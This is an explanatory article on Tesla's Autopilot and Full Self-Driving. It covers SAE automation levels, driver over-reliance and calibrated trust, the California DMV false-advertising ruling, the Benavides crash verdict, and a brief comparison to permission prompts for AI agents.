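# Tesla's self-driving marketing, driver over-reliance, and trust in AI agents

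## Partial automation, Tesla's two products and the terms used here

Tesla has sold two systems that steer a car and control its speed while a person sits behind the wheel. It released Autopilot in October 2015 and began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2016. Both require the driver to watch the road the whole time and take control when something goes wrong. Some drivers stopped watching, and some of those trips ended in fatal crashes.

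Regulators, courts, researchers and Tesla have argued about the cause ever since. Regulators have mostly blamed the product names and the promises of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, which in their view led buyers to expect a car that drives itself. Tesla says that it warned drivers clearly and that those who crashed ignored the warnings. Psychologists who study how people work with machines doubt that either explanation is complete, because hardly anyone can keep watching a machine that almost never fails. A similar argument has begun over AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks for people who may not check the work.

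### Who has to watch the road

Engineers describe driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, launched in 2014. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the US campaign Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), summarizes the 41-page standard in one page, distinguishing the levels mainly by what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

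| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise the feature | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control at the same time |
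| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Drive when the feature asks | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None yet on sale |

The distinction that matters for Tesla's history is between Level 2, which engineers also call partial automation and which requires a human to watch, and Level 4, which does not. PAVE says that a person using a Level 2 feature is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Driving Automation Definitions*, from the website Newly Possible, gives a simpler test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), only features at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, and only those count as automated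 driving.

The numbers indicate who is responsible for what, not how skilled the system is. A Level 2 system may handle city streets, highways and parking lots across a whole country and remain at Level 2, because a person must supervise it. A Level 4 taxi may operate in only a few slow neighborhoods, but its level is higher because it needs no human to fall back on there.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

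Tesla installed the equipment for Autopilot before it had the software. From October 2014, it built the Model S sedan with a forward radar, a forward camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors that reached 16 feet around the car, according to *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0* (Bowers, 2015). On October 14, 2015, it sent Autopilot over the air to as many as 60,000 Model S owners. *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (CAR magazine, 2015) reported that the car could steer itself within a highway lane, match the speed of surrounding traffic and change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator.

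In its launch announcement, quoted by GPS World, Tesla compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions and warned that "the driver is still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car." It also promised relief from the most tedious and dangerous parts of driving. Autopilot has been standard on Teslas built after April 2019, according to the Wikipedia entry *Tesla Autopilot*, and its core has changed little. It keeps pace with traffic and helps to steer within a marked lane.

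When Musk began selling FSD in 2016, he promised customers a car whose owner could sleep in the back during the trip, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Buyers paid for software that Tesla had not yet written. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version for city streets, "FSD Beta", and it widened access over the next two years. In some countries, the package still does not match its name. One Tesla sales page, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, offers parking and summoning features and lists FSD (Supervised) itself under "Upcoming".

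In spring 2024 Tesla dropped "Beta" and renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It announced the name partly through emails offering owners a 30-day free trial. In one, reproduced in Torque News' *Tesla FSD Is No Longer Beta*, Tesla wrote that the system could drive the car almost anywhere under the owner's supervision but did not make it autonomous, and warned, "Do not become complacent."

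The supervised product does far more than Autopilot. Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says the system can change lanes, take highway forks, turn left and right, and steer around other vehicles and objects along a route the driver has chosen. The page also says that none of these features "replace you as the driver", so FSD (Supervised), like Autopilot, is a Level 2 system.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions, a figure that includes customers who paid once up front and excludes free trials. More than 55 percent of Tesla's new cars in North America came with a subscription that quarter.

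Tesla is still changing the products' names. It had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by February 2026, after the state's motor vehicle regulator found that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had both misled buyers (Fox Business, *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*). In October 2026 it renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where Germany had objected, but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Five European countries had approved the system by July. In its *Q&A* (2026), published on December 1, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) expected EU member states to vote on the system soon, possibly on December 15.

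### Robotaxi and Cybercab

Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, parts of which operate without supervision. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an operator in every car, which made it a Level 2 service, as Electrek (2026) pointed out. Tesla then removed the operators city by city. It launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Electrek wrote in April that such rides were very few and that staff often supervised them from outside the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver in each car still supervises the same FSD (Supervised) that customers use.

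Lambert found in October that most of the driverless zones cover only a small part of their city, and that the cars keep to slower routes and largely stay off highways.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla added the two-seat Cybercab, a purpose-built vehicle, to its Austin service. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so nobody inside could take over. Passengers have a stop button that makes the car pull over when it is safe to do so, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry. It is examining how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and how far Tesla relied on treating some of those standards as inapplicable, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*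 (2026).

Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that by early December the Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on December 10. Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles included supervised driving, but most of them were probably supervised, since in October the company had put its unsupervised total at nearly 2 million.

Musk told shareholders on December 3 that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to individuals that month, although the company had not finished the software needed to rescue a stuck car. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that these cars too will work only in certain zones.

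Until Tesla offers unsupervised driving in customers' cars, a person using FSD in their own Model 3 or Model Y is still the driver. The company's current target is the second quarter of 2027, and Lambert notes that even then it plans to start by letting owners add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, inside the Robotaxi zones.

### What is left for the driver

A Level 2 system does most of the physical work of driving. The driver's job is instead to watch both the road and the system, notice when the system is about to make a mistake, and take control in time. The takeover is the moment when the driver has to resume control. A Level 3 system must alert the driver when a takeover is needed, but a Level 2 system need not. It may keep driving toward an obstacle that its sensors have missed or its software has disregarded, and then only the driver can notice the problem.

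A crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how little time that can leave. The car was a Ford, but the division of labor between driver and system was the same as in a Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second, under BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. A car ahead of it abruptly changed lanes, revealing a stationary Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

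Investigators call what the Ford driver did over-reliance, which means depending on a system more than its actual reliability warrants. The driver had been looking at the car's display screen, probably at the navigation, and had left the road to BlueCruise. BlueCruise did not deserve that much confidence. Ford had built its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake for nothing. (The NTSB also found that alcohol had impaired the Honda's driver, which may be why the Honda was standing in a highway lane at all.)

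Automation complacency is a narrower term for checking an automated system less than is needed because it has usually worked. For example, a commuter might turn on FSD for the same drive each morning. In the first week, she watches every merge with her hands near the wheel. After the car has gone three months without a mistake, she starts reading messages at 60 mph. Nobody has told her anything false about the car, but she has stopped watching because it has driven well so far.

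Complacency and over-reliance overlap, since complacency usually leads to over-reliance, but a driver can over-rely without ever having become complacent. Someone who believes from the name that the car drives itself may look away on the first trip, before seeing how well the system works. The difference matters for deciding what went wrong, because a more accurate name might help this driver but do very little for a commuter who became complacent over many uneventful trips.

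Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A driver with calibrated trust in BlueCruise would let it hold the lane on an open highway but take over well before reaching a line of stopped traffic. A driver can also trust a system too little, as when they keep overruling it while it is handling an easy road well.

Calibration depends on knowing where a system is weak, and drivers often have no way to find out. Ford warned in its owner's manual that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. But it did not specifically tell owners that above 65 mph the car would fail to slow for a stopped vehicle, which was the fact that mattered most in San Antonio.

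### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites. If someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, for example, it might look through the folders, pick out some old files and prepare a command to delete them. Many products then show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action before the agent carries it out. The prompt typically shows the exact command and a few choices, such as allowing it once, allowing every command of that kind from now on, or refusing. The user is supposed to read the command before choosing. Because a long task can produce dozens of these prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, most products offer some form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each action.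 Some developers replace the user's review with an automated check, a second model or program that allows or blocks each action. With auto-approve on and no automated check, the agent in this example would delete the files before the user saw the command.

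## The regulators' case: Tesla's names and promises misled drivers

Regulators argue that Tesla's names and promises misled drivers. Their argument draws on about ten years of statements in which Tesla and Musk repeatedly described the cars as able, or almost able, to drive themselves. If they are right, the problem began when people bought the cars, before they had any experience with the system, and Tesla's warnings then had to counter a belief that Tesla itself had created.

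### What Tesla claimed and what its cars could do

On October 19, 2016, Tesla announced that all the cars it was building had "Full Self-Driving Hardware", in a blog post that CleanTechnica reprinted in *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016). Musk told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", the top of the SAE scale. At first, the new cars could do less than the old ones. The Drive reported that Tesla would limit automatic emergency braking, lane holding, active cruise control and collision warning while it calibrated the new equipment.

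Tesla released a promotional video the same month of a Model X traveling from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. The caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." According to the caption, the man was doing nothing and the car was driving itself. Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Almost six years later, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the company had made the video. He was testifying under oath in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. According to Claims Journal (2023), which carried Reuters' account of the testimony, the team had used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance, and drivers had taken control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with no driver, the car hit a fence in Tesla's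 parking lot. Asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the intent was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Musk had said in internal emails that he would tell viewers the video showed future capabilities, but he did not do so in his tweet.

Musk also kept giving dates for full autonomy. The table compares some of his promises, and two of Tesla's own claims, with what customers' cars could do at the time.

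| Date | Claim | What customers' cars could do then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Musk: full autonomy in about three years | Hold a highway lane, match traffic speed, and change lanes when the driver signaled |
| October 2016 | Tesla: all new cars have the hardware for full self-driving. Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Less than before, until Tesla had calibrated the new sensors. The FSD software did not exist |
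| May 2017 | Musk: drivers will be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | Steer and control speed while the driver watched |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | The same. Tesla's first test version for city streets was 18 months away |
| January 2021 | Musk: the car will drive itself more reliably than a human this year | A small group of owners was testing FSD Beta under supervision |
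| May 2021 | Tesla's website: trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | The same |
| July 2023 | Musk: full self-driving, perhaps Level 4 or 5, later this year | FSD Beta was open to all North American buyers of the package, who had to supervise it |
| July 2025 | Musk: unsupervised FSD for personal use in some places by the end of the year | FSD (Supervised), still Level 2 |

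In February 2019, Musk said he was certain that FSD would be "feature complete" that year and added, "That is not a question mark." He sometimes hedged, as in July 2023, when he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

It is hard to win a lawsuit over a missed forecast. Tesla investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk's statements about the timeline amounted to fraud. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, though the investors were free to file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Regulators have a stronger case against the product names and the website line because these describe something already on sale.

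Tesla was also more careful when it spoke to officials. By March 2021 it had told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving. Two months later, according to the DMV, Tesla's website carried the line about trips with no action required.

The video weakens Tesla's best defense, which is that it told every driver to stay alert. Someone who had read in the video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons could take later warnings as legal caution too. That driver could conclude that the car was really driving itself, and look away despite having read and understood each warning.

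### What the California judge decided

The DMV opened an investigation in 2021 and filed formal accusations against Tesla's licenses in November 2023. During the investigation, California's legislature passed a law that specifically banned carmakers from deceiving consumers about how autonomous their vehicles were. According to Claims Journal (2024), an administrative judge denied Tesla's request to dismiss the case in June 2024. That ruling did not address the merits. A five-day hearing followed in July 2025. The judge issued a proposed decision on November 20, and the DMV adopted it with a lighter penalty on December 16, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

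The judge asked what a reasonable consumer would believe after seeing Tesla's claims and whether that belief was true. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that such a consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely "without a human driver's constant, undivided attention", and called this belief "wrong".

This gave the DMV a fairly low standard to meet. It had to show only that buyers would think their attention could lapse now and then, not that they expected to sleep in the back seat. The weaker belief is the right one to worry about for road safety, as the San Antonio crash showed.

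According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge treated the two names differently. Tesla defended "Autopilot" by repeating the comparison to aircraft it had made at the launch. The judge accepted that the word was not "unambiguously false", but said a reasonable person could still take it to mean that the car did not need constant attention. The judge placed Tesla's use of the word in "a long but unlawful tradition" of choosing ambiguous words that mislead customers and let the seller deny it.

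The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, but that defense amounts to admitting that the literal meaning is untrue.

Tesla said the website line described what it intended to build. The judge rejected that argument because Tesla had written the line in the present tense. The judge also noted language suggesting that only "legal reasons" kept Tesla from full autonomy. The 2016 caption had suggested the same thing.

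Tesla's disclaimers did not excuse the names. An investor website, BuyShares, reports that the judge acknowledged the fine print but looked at the "net impression" left by Tesla's branding and advertisements. The findings on the names support the same conclusion. A disclaimer under "Full Self-Driving" can only contradict the name, so the buyer has to work out which to believe. A disclaimer could in principle clear up the ambiguity in "Autopilot", but a seller who puts an ambiguous word in large type and the clarification in small type still benefits from everyone who reads only the large type.

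The judge considered making Tesla compensate customers but decided against it, because the case had not established a measurable financial loss and calculating one would be impractical. The proposed decision instead suspended Tesla's California manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". The judge answered that without such a threat there was no reason to think Tesla would stop.

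The DMV kept the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so the Fremont factory could keep operating, and it gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "autopilot" before the 30-day suspension of its dealer license would begin. (The 60-day figure comes from the DMV's release. Some press reports, including Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025), gave 90 days.) The deadline concerned only "autopilot" because Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

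### Tesla complied, then sued

In January 2026 Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. From February 14, the day the DMV's deadline ran out, it also dropped the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD and offered only a $99 monthly subscription. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* points out that a subscription, unlike the one-time purchase, does not require Tesla to promise that the car will one day drive itself. On February 17 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to keep its licenses.

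Somewhat oddly, Tesla dropped the name Autopilot, which the judge had found merely ambiguous, but kept Full Self-Driving, which the judge had found false, with the word "Supervised" in brackets. Tesla had introduced that word about two years earlier but had used it inconsistently, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*. Customers who might once have settled for Autopilot now had a reason to upgrade to a product still called Full Self-Driving.

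By then Tesla had already asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court, in a complaint dated February 13, to vacate the DMV's order. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. It also wants back the right to use both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing.

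Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that anyone was confused, because it called no consumers as witnesses and "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor". Tesla adds that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla cites both its marketing materials and its manuals for those statements. Tesla also argues that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.

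The DMV's long silence may matter to a court, but it doesn't affect whether the names misled people. Tesla's complaint about evidence is more serious, though its own evidence weakens it. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla presented a poll at the hearing, conducted by an expert it had hired, in which the names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. That is a lot of drivers for a product sold on this scale. Still, "partly confused" covers a wide range of beliefs, and a poll about names cannot show how many of those people later took their eyes off the road.

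Electrek suspects that Tesla sued because the finding threatens its robotaxi business and could help plaintiffs in crash cases, such as the Miami case that ended in a $243 million verdict. According to KFI AM 640, the suit was pending in late February 2026 and the court had not announced a date.

### Which buyers saw which claims

In a separate lawsuit, California buyers want their money back over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. (Electrek estimates that about 4 million cars on the road lack it.) Unlike the DMV, the court had to consider whether buyers had seen the claim. In 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let thousands of them sue together because she found that nearly all had probably seen it. As quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), Lin reasoned that Tesla has no independent dealers,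 that its Autopilot web page was "typically the only written source" of detailed marketing information, and that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the self-driving package would have read it.

On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out Lin's order. The three judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

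The ruling concerns money rather than safety, but the same difficulty affects any attempt to blame a crash on a particular sentence in Tesla's marketing. The driver may have bought the car used, borrowed it, or never opened the web page. But anyone who switches on a system called Autopilot has seen the name. The case against the names is therefore stronger than the case against any one advertisement, provided that a name can change how people drive. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

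### Autonowashing

In a 2020 paper, Liza Dixon, a researcher in Germany who studies how people interact with machines, called this kind of marketing "autonowashing". The term is modeled on greenwashing, in which companies advertise small environmental efforts to look cleaner than they are. Gizmodo Australia quotes her describing autonowashing as the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and its "actual technical capabilities and human supervision needs". Her formal definition, given by the research firm Guidehouse Insights, covers unverified or misleading claims about how much supervision a system requires.

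Autonowashing includes misleading people about how much supervision a car needs. A company can therefore be autonowashing even when it shows a real, unedited trip on which the car made no mistakes, if viewers come away thinking that the driver had nothing to do.

In an interview for The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), Dixon said that carmakers use loose terms, which journalists and the public then pick up. The SAE levels do not correct the false impression this creates because engineers wrote them for one another, and as she put it, "they're not made to be consumed at a glance." Drivers then think they understand the car when they do not. Dixon calls the result miscalibrated trust and says it leads them to take their hands off the wheel and stop paying full attention.

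Dixon also cites Mercedes-Benz, which in 2016 advertised its E-Class by asking whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself". The campaign ran around the time Joshua Brown died when his Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a truck. Consumers complained, the US Federal Trade Commission became involved, and Mercedes withdrew the campaign after initially resisting. Dixon says the company has been more careful since.

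She would start by having all manufacturers adopt the same clear terms. She thinks many cases of autonowashing may already break the federal law against deceptive advertising. Although she named the problem, she treats marketing as one of several causes of over-reliance and does not expect better wording to be enough. She also wants manufacturers to educate drivers and to install good driver monitoring systems, the sensors and software that judge whether a driver is attentive, which she calls "the final step in calibrating trust".

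### Regulators in Europe and China

European authorities could press Tesla over the name before FSD reached most of their roads, because the company needed their approval first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, corrected expectations in November 2025 after Tesla posted about its application on X. RDW said Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the required standards, and that it was not yet clear whether the schedule would hold. In April, RDW approved a more restricted version of FSD than the American one and said in a statement that a car with the system "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

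Tesla changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" about six months later. The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026) reports that regulators had found the old name misleading because the system needs constant supervision. California, where the product was already on sale, took more than four years to reach a decision after opening its investigation.

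Tesla first sold Full Self-Driving in China as "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving", then dropped "FSD" from the name, and in May 2026 replaced "Intelligent" with "Tesla". Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026) attributes the changes to Tesla wanting to avoid trouble with Chinese regulators, who tend to be stricter than American ones. In Hong Kong, which has its own traffic laws, Tesla's English-language site still used the name "Full Self-Driving" that month.

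## Tesla's case: a warned driver is responsible

Tesla's answer to the regulators is that nobody can switch on Autopilot without first learning that they have to watch the road. Even if the name gave a buyer the wrong idea, the driver sees a correction before first using the system and on every later trip. In Tesla's view, a driver who still looks away has misused the product and is solely to blame for a crash.

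### What Tesla tells drivers

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the warnings in a 2019 Model S. The ruling came in the Miami case that later produced the $243 million verdict. Before using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, the owner had to park and enable it on the touchscreen. Tesla says the owner also had to accept a statement of Autosteer's limits there. Each time the driver turned Autosteer on after that, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

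Tesla supplied the owner's manual on the same screen, with several pages of warnings. In one, it told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and only while paying full attention. Tesla has been equally clear in public, at least when a crash is in the news. The Associated Press' *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025) notes that the company has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car itself.

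Tesla defends the word "autopilot" on similar grounds, arguing that an aircraft's autopilot takes over some of the work while the pilot stays in the cockpit and in command. That describes a Level 2 system quite well, but the comparison only helps a driver who knows how pilots use an autopilot.

In an August motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." It argues that any safety feature, including the seat belt, may embolden a few people to take risks while protecting everyone else. If juries make manufacturers pay for those few, Tesla says, manufacturers will leave such features out and more people will die. This argument assumes that supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving. Tesla also points out that under the SAE standard, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use the system.

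A 2026 crash in Texas fits this argument well. A Model 3 ran into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, but Campbell (2026) calls it FSD in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* and adds that NHTSA is also investigating.

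A Level 2 system has to let the driver override it, because the driver is responsible for the car. A fully pressed accelerator doesn't prove recklessness, since people sometimes mistake it for the brake. But that mistake can happen in any car, and it would be hard to blame on a product name.

### Two California juries sided with Tesla

Tesla won the first two Autopilot cases to reach a jury, both in California state courts in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street while on Autopilot. She said the airbag had broken her jaw. Tesla replied that it had warned drivers in its manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not pilot itself.

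The second case concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Two passengers survived with serious injuries. Their lawyers said Autopilot had suddenly turned the car off the road. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. In October a Riverside County jury decided, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

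Only the Hsu verdict supports the argument from warnings. The Riverside jury decided a narrower question, whether the car had malfunctioned, and could have found for Tesla without considering what Lee knew. Both cases also concerned people inside the Tesla. A driver has arguably accepted the conditions shown on the screen, but a bystander never agreed to them.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

That was the situation in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He had bought his Model S about three months earlier, partly to help with this drive.

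Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with hardly any lighting. McGee had Autopilot on, and because the road was not a highway, the cruise control was limited to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car kept steering itself, but the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car's sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, yet the car did not brake or sound an alarm. It crossed the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

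McGee told the 911 operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at his speed.

### What each side argued

Benavides' family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation in June 2025 but let them argue other claims and seek punitive damages. The jury therefore had to decide whether Tesla had designed the car badly or warned drivers inadequately, not whether its marketing had deceived anyone.

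The plaintiffs first complained that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although Tesla's manual reserved it for highways. They said Tesla should have used geofencing, which restricts a feature to approved roads. Tesla replied that only one car on sale in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing, and that the Cadillac was a hands-free system built around maps, whereas a Tesla followed lane markings with its cameras. But the car had already capped McGee's speed because he was not on a highway, so it evidently had some way to tell highways from other roads.

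Their second complaint was that Tesla did too little to make McGee pay attention. Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores its warnings. Tesla calls this a "strikeout", and McGee had 23 in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already struck out once on the night of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use. Tesla said that checking for hands on the wheel was normal in 2019. It also said that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, which was true, although he was looking at the floor.

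The plaintiffs also said the car should have braked for the Tahoe, but Tesla had the better argument on this point. The car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", in which the software gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. No car of that time braked automatically for a vehicle outside its lane, because that would have caused too many false alarms. In its opening statement, Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and it says they never did.

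Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds before the crash. But according to the judge's pre-trial order, the message about braking appeared 66 seconds before the crash, and the only later alert came when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. Most of the alerts therefore came more than a minute before the crash, too early to help the driver as he searched for his phone.

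Tesla also said McGee had admitted that he never read the manual. That is a good defense in Florida, because a badly worded warning cannot have caused a crash if the driver never read it. But it is awkward for Tesla's broader argument, which depends on written warnings reaching drivers.

McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he had known before the crash that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that stopping at the sign was his job. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can accept that he is in charge and still count on the car to catch his mistakes. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had felt that dropping a phone didn't matter much because "My car's got it". She conceded that she had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused people.

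Musk had encouraged the same expectation. In September 2016 he said that with Autosteer on, the car would most likely brake to a complete stop for anything large or dense in its way, even "an alien spaceship". Nobody showed that McGee had heard this, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. Bloom still allowed statements about Autopilot in general as evidence of what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is one of Florida's tests for a defective design.

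### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla owes only its share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages.

| Part of the award | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
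| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared by both | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla could have paid much less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla had refused, Fortune (2025) reported.

The jury rejected Tesla's claim that McGee was the sole cause, but assigned him most of the fault. To add punitive damages, it needed "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains. Either is a much harsher finding than a bad design choice.

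The jury's reason for faulting Tesla is less clear. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the complaints about unsuitable roads and weak monitoring. But Tesla pointed out in its motion that nothing in the record showed which theory they relied on.

Tesla also blamed the size of the award on a side issue, the plaintiffs' claim to the jury that Tesla hid data from McGee's car. Cummings said after the trial that she thought this claim was why the jury had awarded punitive damages. Tesla denied any cover-up and noted that Bloom had held the data issue irrelevant to punitive damages. But in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an outside researcher had recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase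 Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Still, if Cummings is right, part of the $200 million was punishment for Tesla's behavior after the crash and is little evidence about Autopilot.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to throw out or at least reduce the punitive damages. Like Tesla, they argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions.

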